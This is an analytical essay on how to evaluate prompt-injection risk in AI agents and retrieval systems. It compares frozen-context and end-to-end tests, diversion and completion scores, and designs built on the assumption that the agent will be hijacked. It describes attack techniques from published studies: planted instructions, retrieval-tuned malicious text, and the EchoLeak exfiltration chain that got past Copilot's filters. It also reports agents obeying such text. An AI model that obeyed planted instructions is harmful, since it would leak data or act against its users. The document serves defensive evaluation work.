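Testers who get stuck may therefore receive a "leg-up". The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), which sets technical standards for the DORA tests, describes leg-ups as "occasional assistance" for testers who cannot reach the next planned stage. They generally provide either information, such as the bank's explanation of how a payment system works, or access, such as a login to its internal network.

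Before the attack begins, the testers write a plan that sets out each expected route, the leg-ups they might need, and the deadline for providing each one. The control team and the test manager, who works for the supervising authority, must both approve the plan. The control team then prepares the leg-ups in advance so it can hand them over without alerting the security staff. If the testers have not reached a milestone by its deadline, the control team gives them the planned leg-up where necessary and they move on. Testers may also ask for help that was not in the plan, but the control team and the test manager must approve that too.

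The ECB requires the testers to log leg-ups along with all their other actions. The log provides evidence for the final report, and the testers later use it to replay the attack with the security staff.

Giving testers a deadline before granting them entry is more informative than granting it from the start. They first attempt the step under realistic conditions, which shows whether they can complete it in the time available. The leg-up then shows what would follow if they did. In CISA's test of the water utility, the testers similarly received help only after the staff had cut off the first intrusions.

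The ECB recognises that testers may be stuck because they ran out of time or because the bank defended itself successfully. A useful log records which one happened. In the second case, the leg-up takes the testers past a defence that had stopped them, and a report that omits this will make the bank look weaker than it was.

Evaluators must also decide how large a leg-up should be. When the bank supplies information, the ECB asks whether an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and without legal or ethical limits. mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a field guide for people who run these tests, argues that the framework often doesn't explain when or how to use leg-ups, and recommends the smallest one that will keep the test going. If testers cannot get past a login page and the bank makes them network administrators, they skip every barrier in between, including some that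 might have stopped them.

Giving the attacker a little help at a time suits a bank that wants to find the weak points along a whole attack path, because it leaves more of the path to test. A test meant to show that one particular defense holds still calls for giving the attacker a lot of help.

If the bank's security staff catch the testers and no ordinary leg-up can keep the exercise going, the Commission's standards allow the two sides to cooperate as a last resort. In one version, "catch-and-release", the testers carry on until the staff detect them, and then resume. This can still reveal weaknesses in later steps, but it no longer tests whether the staff would have noticed those steps unprompted.

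### The objection about likelihood

Critics of granted steps can fairly object that the results don't show how likely an attack is. A bank may learn that an intruder on its internal network could redirect payments, but not whether one attacker in ten or one in a million would get onto that network. If the bank can afford only one repair, the test won't show whether to strengthen its outer or inner defences. An evaluator who grants enough steps can also make almost any system look dangerous.

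Control evaluations are especially open to this objection because they assume hostile intent, which is hard to measure. Their results are conditional on that intent and don't estimate how likely it is. Software engineers make similar assumptions about programs. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* advises them to treat every other process as compromised "and out to trick you", even without a reason to suspect it.

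These tests are still useful, even though the objection is right about what they measure. Evaluators can gather evidence about the granted step separately, as Finney did by checking real servers. They can also be more confident about a barrier than about the likelihood of an attack reaching it. The chance that someone will take over a renderer changes whenever an attacker finds a new bug, but a sound barrier behind it protects users either way.

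The objection matters more when a defender has to set priorities, and Chromium has a rough but practical answer. Its *severity guidelines* reserve the Critical rating for flaws that give an attacker the user's full privileges on the computer. An older version lists complete exploit chains as an example and notes that the individual bugs in a chain get lower ratings. An escape from the renderer's sandbox can do as much damage as a Critical flaw, but Chromium usually rates it High because the attacker must compromise the renderer first. Chromium aims to get fixes to all users in under 30 days for Critical flaws and under 60 for High ones.

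Chromium thus grants the attacker this step but gives the result less weight. The reduction is a convention, not an estimate of probability, so it is the same size whether renderer takeovers are rare or common. If AI tools keep making takeovers easier, as Calif's work suggests they might, a reduction of one level could become too large. But when attackers are already using a flaw, Chromium aims to release a fix within seven days, whatever the severity rating.

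## When injected text is placed in front of the model

Most tests of indirect prompt injection are frozen-context tests, which assume the injected text has been retrieved and measure only whether the model obeys it. The assumption seems fair in one respect, since text in the context is worth much less to an attacker than a stolen contract. But the same words have to get through both retrieval and the model's resistance, and experiments from 2026 show that these two steps are less separate than they look.

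### From a question to an answer

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up documents before it answers. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reviewed three popular toolkits for building such systems and derived a common pipeline. The system first cuts its documents into chunks and indexes them. When a user asks something, up to three components handle the request in turn.

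1. The retriever scores every chunk against the question and keeps the best few. A sparse retriever, such as the standard formula BM25, looks for shared words. A dense retriever uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The reranker, which some systems leave out, sorts this shortlist again with a slower and more accurate model.
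3. The generator, a language model, reads the top of the list along with the question and writes the answer.

Planted text can fail at any of these points. Chunking may split it, the retriever may rank honest documents above it, or the reranker may push it below the cut-off. Some systems also clean documents before indexing them. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, hid instructions in parts of web pages that human readers don't normally see. Without defences, models followed the instructions for 24.9% of queries, averaged over five hiding places. When the system stripped out hidden markup first, the figure fell to 13.1%. A tester who pastes the text straight into the context doesn't learn whether cleaning would have removed it.

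### Why testers skip the search

The historical model for granting this step is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which AI agents read email, browse, book travel and pay bills. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks with a range of attacker goals to make 629 security tests. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it. AgentDojo uses that list to work out which tool outputs the agent has to read, and puts the attack in those outputs. The agent still chooses its own tools, which makes AgentDojo more realistic than InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that feeds the model a single malicious tool output. An agent that does the task properly will always encounter the attack, though one that does it badly can miss it.

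Researchers still use this design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 task combinations that places attacks where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in email bodies and files.

If a test includes the search and the attack fails, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model resisted the injected text or never received it. When every model receives the same text in the same place, differences between their scores are easier to attribute to the models. Skipping the search is also cheap. Running all 629 tests on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, whereas testing the search requires a realistic collection of documents, and the result will depend on that collection.

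For some tasks, placing the injected text in front of the model doesn't make the test less realistic, because the user tells the agent where to look and it doesn't need a search engine to find the text. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and another asks it to find a colleague's address on a particular website.

Other testers have guaranteed retrieval in more artificial ways. Chang and colleagues list several, including having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the malicious one, and using a collection that contains only one document, the malicious one, so that the search can't fail to find it.

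A tester who assumes the injected text will be retrieved must still decide where in the context to place it. In AgentDojo, attacks near the end of a tool's output worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time on average against GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a real attacker could sometimes influence the position, for instance if a tool sorts its results by date, but AgentDojo did not model this.

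### Seven attacks with and without the search

The online-shopping experiment by Yin and colleagues is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of test. It used queries and products from a public Amazon dataset, with 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, the reranker passed five to the generator, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the generator.

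The team attacked products that the reranker had originally placed sixth or tenth, too low to reach the generator without an attack. Each attack had 800 targets, with 200 queries for each combination of two retrievers and two starting ranks. An attempt counted as a success if the product's title appeared among the three recommendations.

The seven attacks belong to three families. Instruction override adds a fixed command to the product description. In CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and TAP, another language model writes persuasive text and refines it. The other three are gradient-based, meaning they use the target model's internal workings to search for text strings that raise the product's position.

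"Frozen context" has a narrower meaning here than in the studies that Yin's team was checking, which fed a fixed list of products straight to the generator. The paper's main text describes its own frozen test in almost the same way, as a swap inside the set of products that the generator receives. But the algorithm in the appendix puts the attacked product in a fixed slot of the reranker's input, then runs both the reranker and the generator. The results match the algorithm. In the frozen test with BM25, only 65.0% of the instruction-override products that started at rank ten reached the generator, whereas all of them would have if the tester had put them there. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the search, and the frozen figures are not directly comparable with the 80% success rates in earlier studies.

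For products that started at rank ten, instruction override fell from 41.0% in the frozen test to 12.0% end to end with BM25, and from 46.0% to 17.5% with the dense retriever. TAP and CORE-Review fell less. CORE-Reason did better end to end than in the frozen test with both retrievers.

The gradient-based attacks never got above 2.5% in either test for these products, or above 6.5% for products that started at rank six. They rarely succeeded even with retrieval granted, so the search can't be the main cause of what Yin and colleagues describe as their collapse in the full pipeline.

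The two tests also rank the attacks differently. With BM25, the frozen test puts TAP first, CORE-Review second and CORE-Reason third, while the end-to-end test reverses that order. A team that used the frozen test to decide which attack to defend against first would have wrongly started with TAP, which ranks last end to end.

How much the frozen test overstates the danger depends on the product's starting rank. At rank ten, average success across the seven attacks fell from 28.5% to 21.4% with BM25 and from 31.5% to 24.0% with the dense retriever. At rank six, it fell only from 34.3% to 32.0% with BM25, and it rose from 31.4% to 34.1% with the dense retriever. It is fair to say that frozen tests exaggerate the danger of crude attacks on poorly ranked products, but not of well-written attacks on products that were already close to being recommended.

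### Why the two rates do not multiply

An evaluator might try to correct a frozen result by separately measuring how often the attacked document survives retrieval, then multiplying the two rates. The figures for rank ten provide a check on this method. In those figures, the document survived if it was still among the ten that the retriever passed on.

| Attack | Retriever | Frozen success | Survived retrieval | Product of the two | Measured end to end |
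|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | BM25 | 41.0% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 12.0% |
| Instruction override | Dense | 46.0% | 68.0% | 31.3% | 17.5% |
| TAP | BM25 | 57.0% | 89.5% | 51.0% | 39.5% |
| TAP | Dense | 56.5% | 87.0% | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| CORE-Review | BM25 | 51.5% | 89.5% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| CORE-Review | Dense | 58.5% | 95.0% | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| CORE-Reason | BM25 | 44.5% | 91.0% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
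| CORE-Reason | Dense | 54.5% | 98.5% | 53.7% | 59.0% |

With BM25, multiplication predicts 20.7% for instruction override, but the measured rate was 12.0%. For CORE-Reason, it predicts 40.5%, and the measured rate was 48.0%. The prediction for CORE-Review is almost exactly right, so an evaluator who had checked only that row would probably have trusted the method.

Multiplying the stages' success rates fails because the attacker makes a single edit that affects every stage. The command that sways the reranker and the generator also makes the description a worse match for the shopper's query, so the product may drop out of the search results or appear at a different rank. Multiplication assumes that a product that survives the search reaches the later stages under the same conditions as in the frozen test. More generally, rates can be multiplied only if each was measured under the conditions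 the previous stage produces.

The prediction for instruction override goes wrong because of extra losses at the reranker, which neither of the two multiplied rates measures separately. In the frozen test with BM25, the reranker passed 65.0% of the attacked products to the generator. End to end, it passed on only 15.5% of them, or about 31% of those that survived retrieval. The generator then recommended 77% of the products it received, compared with 63% in the frozen test. The pattern was the same for TAP, where the reranker passed on 60% of the products in the frozen test but 45% of the survivors end to end, and the generator recommended nearly all the products it received in both.

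Position is probably part of the explanation. In a separate experiment, the team moved attacked products between the sixth and tenth slots and kept the other eight products in place. When instruction override was used on products that started at rank ten, the reranker put 66% of them in its top three from the tenth slot, but only 31% from the sixth. The frozen test had pinned all of these products to the tenth slot, where this attack worked more often. A product from the real search could land in any of the ten slots.

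The surviving half of the products was also selected for still matching the query well enough after the edit, so the reranker may treat these products differently from the rest. The published rates do not separate this effect from the effect of position.

CORE-Reason departs from the prediction in the other direction. Its text echoes the shopper's query, and retrievers score such text higher, so the search helps the attack. Each figure in the table is based on 200 products, so the rise from 44.5% to 48.0% is only seven products and could by itself be chance. But CORE-Reason did better end to end in all four comparisons, and the largest rise, at rank six with the dense retriever, was from 55.0% to 75.5%.

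So a frozen result isn't always an upper limit on the danger. It is one only if the test conditions favor the attack at least as much as real conditions would, and here the real search evidently produced a list that suited the attack better than the tester's fixed list. A tester who wants an upper limit should try several positions and keep the highest success rate, because in this experiment attacks worked best in the sixth slot against the generator and in the tenth against the reranker.

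Leaving out the reranker can also lead evaluators to underestimate an attack. Yin and colleagues kept retrieval frozen and compared giving the generator the product list directly with first passing it through a reranker that kept all ten products. With the reranker, the four non-gradient-based attacks succeeded about 25 percentage points more often on average. The reranker had moved the attacked products up the list before the generator saw them.

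The exact rates may not carry over to other systems. The team tested one small model, chosen partly because it is easy to attack, on one product catalogue. The pipeline used only titles and descriptions, while real shops also use ratings and sales figures, which are harder to forge. These limits matter less for the multiplication check, since a few clear failures are enough to show the method is unreliable.

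### An attacker who aims at the search

Chang and colleagues planted one malicious document for each of 100 queries in each of their 11 collections, then checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. Ordinary malicious text never did, but tuned text did almost every time on most of the collections.

The tuning cost $0.21 per target query with two of the commercial embedding services tested, and $0.76 with the most expensive one. Neither price is an obstacle for someone who wants a confidential contract. Because the two results describe different attackers facing the same search, a single retrieval rate for "prompt injection" would be close to meaningless.

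The zero applies to a careless attacker, whose planted text was a general command to ignore everything else and answer "Yes" and was unrelated to the subject of any query. De Stefano and colleagues instead planted documents that contained false answers to the user's question. Two or more of these, untuned, worked about as well as tuned documents. An attacker who wants the email assistant to find a planted message when an employee asks about a supplier can start by making the message about that supplier.

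A public contest gives some idea of how well attackers do when they know how the search works. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a simulated email assistant at four levels of difficulty. The attacker's email was always in the context at the first two levels, but the assistant had to find it by searching at the other two. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model, so at most 9,000 failed at retrieval. The search's own success rate can't be calculated from these totals because they include the levels where retrieval was guaranteed. The levels with a search weren't consistently harder. Against GPT-4o-mini, teams did worst at the first level, where retrieval was guaranteed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely, because later barriers stopped almost all the rest.

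The near-perfect retrieval rates depend on the attacker anticipating roughly what the user will ask, since the tuning targets a particular query. Exact wording matters less. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the queries, retrieval fell by less than ten points on most collections, and tuning for several phrasings at once recovered the loss.

The attacker also needs a good guess about which embedding model the system uses. In tests on a collection of financial questions, a search based on OpenAI's model retrieved text tuned for a small Qwen model only 10% of the time. Text tuned for OpenAI's model did much better, with an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

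The attack was harder on MS MARCO, a set of web passages, and ArguAna, a set of debating arguments, where it needed longer text and typically reached 80% to 90%. The difficulty depended on how closely the legitimate documents already matched the query, and the size of the collection made no clear difference. A planted email about a supplier should therefore be less likely to be retrieved from a mailbox full of detailed correspondence with that supplier than from one with little about it, whichever mailbox is larger.

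Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings, with no reranker and no word matching. Hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with a word-matching score such as BM25, may be much harder to attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that hybrid retrieval cut the success rate of a different attack, tuned only for embeddings, from 38% to zero in a sample of 50. When the attacker tuned the text for both methods, the success rate rose to between 20% and 44%. An evaluator of that system would therefore have overestimated the risk by assuming near-certain retrieval and underestimated it by relying on the zero.

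Chang and colleagues also compared their full attacks on email agents with a version that assumed the malicious text was already in the context. This assumption understated the success of one attack and overstated that of another. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code in 4% of trials with retrieval assumed, but in 26% when the tuned text went through the search. When the attack was meant to make the agent forward a self-copying message, the model complied in 83% of trials with retrieval assumed and in at most 64% with the search included. Each figure comes from only ten queries, repeated five times, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

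The full attack could do better than the version that assumed retrieval because only the full attack's text included the words added to get the document retrieved. The paper suggests that a closer match to the query can also make the agent more likely to act on what it finds. A frozen test meant to show how a model will respond to a tuned attack should at least contain the tuned text.

### When to grant retrieval

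Evaluators can fairly assume that the system retrieves the injected text when they are comparing models or when the attacker controls delivery. They should test retrieval when they want to estimate the risk of a deployed system or rank attacks.

To compare models, a tester needs to give each one the same text, in the same positions, inside otherwise identical systems. The rest of the system can change the outcome more than the model does. When retrieval of the malicious text was assumed, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2% of trials as a single agent, but in 58% when Chang and colleagues tested it in a team of agents that passed work to one another. They had also adapted the text to suit the team. A test with fixed text can show which model is easier to mislead in a given setting, but not how often the attack would work on a company's own system.

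An attacker controls delivery when the user's own action puts the text in front of the model, such as opening a message and asking for a summary, uploading a file for review, or giving the agent a web address. If an employee opens the planted email and asks the email assistant for a summary, there is no search to test. If the employee asks for recent messages about a supplier, the planted email has to compete with legitimate ones to be retrieved. A company that offers both features needs a test result for each.

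An estimate of deployment risk has to include the real search, with a realistic collection of documents and whatever cleaning and reranking the system uses. The tester should try at least one attacker who ignores the search and one who tunes for it, because the two can get opposite results from the same system. It also helps to report retrieval separately from whether the model follows the injected instructions. Guo and Wei report both how far malicious pages move in the search rankings and how often models follow the instructions. They pair each malicious page with a harmless counterpart, so a tester can separate the effect of retrieving a page from the effect of its instruction.

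If a tester can't run the search, the frozen result is still worth reporting as a conditional success rate, which is how often the model follows the injected instructions if they reach it in that position. Multiplying that rate by a retrieval rate from another study would give what looks like an estimate of real risk, but it could be much too high or much too low.

Evaluators need to include the search when ranking attacks, even if nobody needs an exact probability, because some attacks get through it better than others. They also need to include it when ranking defences, since some defences work by keeping the text from reaching the model.

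## When the agent obeys but the attacker's goal is not reached

A model can obey planted text and the attack can still fail. The email assistant may look for the contract and pick the wrong file, or attach the right file and have the outgoing filter block the message. Evaluators disagree about whether to count such a run as a successful attack. In a 2025 test by Meta researchers, counting such runs raised the measured success rate by a factor of five to about 20.

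### Two scores for the same attacks

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents, AI systems that use websites by clicking and typing. The agents worked on isolated copies of GitLab, a site where programmers store code, and the discussion forum Reddit. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could change a page only by posting an issue or a comment. There were 12 attacker goals on GitLab and nine on Reddit, such as deleting a project belonging to the agent's user or changing the email address on that user's account. Each goal was paired with two harmless user requests and two ways of writing the attack, making 84 tasks. The test sent the agent straight to the page with the planted text, so it took for granted that the agent would reach it.

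Each run received two scores. A language model scored diversion by reading the agent's reasoning and actions and judging whether the agent had left the user's task. A fixed rule checked for completion, meaning that the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end of the run.

| Model | Diverted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
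| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

All five models had some defence against planted instructions, either a warning in their own instructions or special training. In whole tasks, o1 left the user's task 72 times and finished the attack 14 times. GPT-4o left the user's task 19 times and finished the attack once.

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", meaning the agents were too clumsy to finish what the attacker wanted. They have good evidence for it. On ordinary tasks from the same two sites, with no attack, the agents they tested succeeded only 2% to 21% of the time, and o1 did best. They also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user request. In nearly half the cases its first action served the attacker, but it often then clicked something irrelevant, even when its reasoning showed it was still trying to carry out the attack.

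An attack can also fail for reasons other than the agent's incompetence. One version of the attack put the whole instruction on the page, and the other revealed the harmful part only in a link's address. Without the warning, the link version diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81.0% of the time, but Claude never completed it. The plain version diverted Claude only 26.2% of the time, but Claude completed it in 7.1% of tasks. An evaluator who ranked the two versions by diversion would therefore have put the less dangerous one first. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the full address. If so, the attacker had failed to tell the agent what to do, and a more skilled agent would have failed too.

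### Newer agents finish more of what they start

These results describe agents from early 2025, and some later papers use only part of WASP. *PIArena* (2026) and *AgentWatcher* (2026) both show a model only the page that contains the planted text and judge its response. This is a reasonable way to test a defence meant to prevent diversion, but it can't show whether newer agents complete more attacks.

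*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer. In the main test, which placed the agent directly at the planted text, agents attempted the attacker's goal in up to 92.5% of cases and completed it in up to 66.2%. Liao and colleagues later tested newer models in a more realistic version, where the agent had to find the page itself. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 83% of attacks and its successor, Opus 4.6, completed 50%. Few attacks on either model failed because the agent was unable to carry them out, and Liao and colleagues attribute Opus 4.6's lower rate to better defences against planted instructions.

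*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) staged 142 attacks in Android apps and recorded full and partial execution separately. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fully executed 59 attacks and partly executed five. It therefore finished about 92% of the attacks it began to carry out, compared with about 19% for o1 in WASP. The two tests differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure progress, but unfinished attacks were clearly the minority in *MobileWorldSafety*.

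Counting partly executed attacks as successes can change how models rank. Chen and colleagues count them, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an attack success rate of 47.5% and GUI-Owl, a model specialised in operating screens, 44.3%. If only fully executed attacks count, the rates fall to 33.3% for Claude and 36.8% for GUI-Owl, which makes Claude the safer of the two.

The problem persists in the latest models. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports that when coding agents controlled robots, planted instructions succeeded in 81.8% to 90.9% of cases across five settings, some of which used GPT-6 Astra. The sample was probably small, since nine and ten successes out of 11 would give those percentages.

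### Which failure should count

Evaluators who count diversion argue that the security failure happens when the agent starts following the attacker's instructions. Whether it then completes the attack depends on its skill, which developers are working to improve. A company that relied on low completion scores in 2025 could have lost its protection just by upgrading the model. A low score can also make a model look secure when it doesn't resist attacks at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, was harder to attack than the similar-sized Qwen3-4B, but also worse at its ordinary tasks. Gemma may have seemed resistant partly because it couldn't follow complicated instructions from anyone.

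Completion scores can also miss attacks whose effects come later. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of agents that pays a company's suppliers. The test email contained a genuine invoice and a planted note asking for the supplier's bank account to be changed. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven the agent changed the account. The attacker never received any money because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account details. A test that checked only for stolen money would record 40 failed attacks, although in seven of them the next payment to the supplier would have gone to whatever account the agent had entered.

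Other evaluators count only completed attacks, and they point out that a barrier stopped some of the unfinished ones. Companies add an outgoing filter because they expect the model to be fooled sometimes. If every time the agent is diverted counts as a breach, a system with the filter scores the same as one without it, and the score gives the company no reason to pay for the filter.

Diversion is also harder to measure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* used a language model to predict from the agent's first response whether an attack would succeed. This judge never missed a successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it scored as successes against Qwen3-4B succeeded. Against GPT-5, a far more capable model, the figure was 29.4%. In some of the remaining cases the agent may have tried to obey and failed, and in others the judge may have misread the response.

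Each side is right about some of the runs. A run scores as diverted but not completed whether a filter stopped it or the agent clicked the wrong button. If the company installs a better model, the filter will probably still block the attack, but an agent that would have clicked the wrong button may now complete it. Evaluators therefore need to find out why each run stopped.

### How to label an unfinished run

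The cause of the failure is nearly always a safeguard, a lack of skill, an artefact of the test, or chance. A tester can often guess the cause from the log, but usually has to rerun part of the attack to confirm it.

1. Find the last thing the agent did for the attacker and what stopped the next step.
2. Look for faults in the test, such as a missing file, a broken tool or a time limit that the real product doesn't have. Fix them and run the attack again. In one WASP setup, o1 wrote its commands in a format that the surrounding software could not read, so Evtimov and colleagues left those results out of their analysis.
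3. If a safeguard seems to have stopped the run, switch it off and replay the run from the same point. If the attack now succeeds, the safeguard deserves the credit. If it still fails, another cause was waiting behind the safeguard.
4. With the safeguard still off, give the agent the attacker's goal as an honest request from the user. If it fails repeatedly, it lacks the skill. AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces described earlier, includes a check of this kind. If the agent refuses because the request looks harmful, a person or a script can try the remaining steps instead.
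5. Repeat the original attack unchanged. If it sometimes succeeds, the first failure was chance.

A model's training can also be a safeguard. If the agent recognises the attack halfway through and stops in every replay, its training stopped the attack. If it stops in only some replays, the failure should be labelled as chance, and an attacker who can try again will eventually succeed.

Another experiment by Alhindi shows why the replays matter. Alhindi ran AgentDojo attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, first with every function available and then with only those that the user's task needed. With every function available, 358 of 747 attacks succeeded. With the functions limited, 35 of those 358 still succeeded. The limits can't be credited with stopping all of the other 323, because they blocked a call to a function the attack needed in only 233. The remaining 90 failed without a blocked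 call, for example because the model happened not to follow the planted text that time. Another 17 attacks succeeded with the limits on after failing with them off, which also shows how much the results vary by chance.

The label then determines whether an unfinished run earns partial credit, which depends on the claim.

| What stopped the run | The model can be hijacked | The system leaks data today | The system would leak with a more skilled model |
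|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Credit | No credit | No credit if the safeguard works equally well on the new model |
| Lack of skill | Credit | No credit | Credit as far as the next barrier |
| Test artefact | Credit if the agent had already obeyed | Repeat the run | Repeat the run |
| Chance | Credit | No credit for this run, but some repeats should succeed | Credit |

When an agent obeys the attacker but fails for lack of skill, evaluators should credit the attack only up to the next barrier, because a more capable agent would still have to get past it. For example, if an email assistant can't find the contract it was told to send, evaluators haven't learned whether the outgoing filter would have caught the email.

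### Ten invented runs

Suppose a tester attacks the email assistant ten times, with the planted email in the model's context each time.

| Run | What the assistant did | What the checks showed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent the contract to the attacker | No check needed | Completed |
| 2 and 3 | Ignored the planted text | No check needed | Not diverted |
| 4 | Tried to send the contract, but the filter blocked it | The attack succeeded with the filter off | Safeguard |
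| 5 | Began looking for the contract, then warned the employee and stopped | It did the same in every replay | Safeguard |
| 6 | Sent the attacker an old price list | It also chose the wrong file when the employee asked for the contract | Lack of skill |
| 7 | Searched for the contract and gave up | It could not find it for the employee either | Lack of skill |
| 8 | Searched for the contract and found nothing | The tester had forgotten to put the contract in the mailbox | Test artefact |
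| 9 | Found the contract but ran out of steps | The real product has no step limit | Test artefact |
| 10 | Sent the contract to a mistyped address | It got the address right in most replays | Chance |

The diversion score is eight out of ten, and the completion score is one out of ten. The diversion score is the right figure for a developer who wants to know whether the model needs better training, because in runs 8 and 9 the assistant had already obeyed the attacker before the test went wrong.

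For a claim about the system today, the tester should repeat runs 8 and 9 and exclude them until then, which makes the completion score one out of eight. The company might reasonably count two, because in run 10 the contract was sent outside the company and a stranger may now have it, even though the attacker doesn't.

If the company plans to install a more skilled model, runs 1 and 10 count as likely thefts, and runs 6 and 7 might too. The filter missed the contract in runs 1 and 10 but caught it in run 4, so it might or might not have caught it in runs 6 and 7. If both safeguards work as well as before, the estimate is two to four thefts out of eight. The tester can narrow this range by attaching the contract by hand to the messages a competent assistant would have sent in runs 6 and 7 and checking whether the filter stops them. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but enough to show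 that the filter needs work.

### The labels in ASPI

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme close to this but records something different. It tests what happens when an agent asks the user a clarifying question and the answer contains planted instructions. It adapts AgentDojo into 728 cases, each pairing a user task with an attack. For OpenAI's o3, attack success rose from 1.8% when the planted text arrived in ordinary tool results to 34.0% when it arrived in the user's answer. Some newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 2% in both conditions, and GPT-5.5 rose from zero to 4.9%.

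To understand these results, Sehwag and colleagues had language models assign each run one of five labels. Full compliance means the agent carried out every step of the attacker's goal, and partial compliance means it carried out only some, for instance by using the right target with the wrong details. The other three labels are for runs in which the agent recognised the attack and refused, ignored the attack, or left too little evidence to tell.

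The ASPI paper counts partial compliance as a successful attack in its summaries of compliance, but counts only full compliance when it checks how reliable its labels are. Its headline rates use neither definition because they come from AgentDojo's fixed checks on the result. A reader comparing ASPI with another test has to know which definition each number is based on.

Evaluators may like completion scores because judges can assign them more reliably. In their reliability check, Sehwag and colleagues measured agreement between a judge model and human raters with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.905 on the single question of whether the agent had fully complied, and 0.815 across all five labels.

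ASPI's labels record how far the agent got, but not which of the four causes stopped it. Runs 4, 6 and 10 above would probably all count as partial compliance, although a filter stopped run 4, a lack of skill stopped run 6 and bad luck stopped run 10. An evaluator could use the labels to find the partial runs with little effort and replay only those.

### EchoLeak, an attack that got past every barrier

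A safeguard that stopped one attack may not stop the next. EchoLeak, the poisoned-email attack, was a complete attack chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it (CVE-2025-32711) in June 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so the chain is known from the researchers' demonstration.

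The attack got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that restricted which sites could supply images.

If the link rule had stopped a tester's attack, the tester would have been right to label that run "safeguard". But the result would have shown little about whether the rule could stop an attacker with more time to study it. The tester could have learned more by granting the attacker a way past the rule and testing whether the browser policy held by itself. EchoLeak also shows that diversion can happen outside the laboratory, since it worked end to end in a product that companies were already using.

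### Designs that assume the agent will be hijacked

Some designers assume that planted text will sometimes take control of the model, so they limit what it can do afterwards, no longer relying on it to resist. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to do this. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

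CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. As Alhindi describes it, a trusted model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and other software tracks where each value came from. A rule can then block a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email. The email assistant's plan for "summarise recent messages about this supplier" would not include sending anything, so a planted email could not add that step.

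A test of such a design has to assume the agent has already been hijacked. If the tester only plants text, the model will sometimes resist or make a mistake, and the design will get credit for stopping attacks that never reached it. Alhindi measured the difference by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With the limits in place, 7% of attacks succeeded using planted text and 27% succeeded using the script. The 7% partly reflects how GPT-4o-mini, the agent's model, responded to the text, so the 27% comes much closer to measuring what the limits themselves can stop.

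The attacker also needs goals that can be achieved with the permitted functions. Every attack that beat Alhindi's limits used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of the successful planted-text attacks, the agent had permission to pay a bill and paid the attacker instead. The limits would have scored perfectly on a test in which every attack needed a forbidden function.

Evaluators can also assume the hijack succeeds by replaying attacks that have already worked. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that learns an agent's normal behaviour and blocks unusual actions. They replayed 2,081 recorded runs in which the attacker had reached the goal, and the better version of the defence blocked 96.8% of them. Because every recorded attack had succeeded, attacks that would have failed anyway through lack of skill or chance could not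 inflate the score. But recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their last check would not reliably catch a fake invoice that looked just like a real one, and an attacker who knew about the defence would presumably send one. A fair test should let the attacker know the defence's rules and choose actions to fit them.

The test should also include ordinary work, because a system that refuses everything is safe but useless. When nobody was attacking, Alhindi's agent completed 58% of its tasks with the limits and 68% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. CaMeL may reduce task completion more. Sequeira and colleagues cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which it completed none of the open-ended tasks. In those tasks, an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step.

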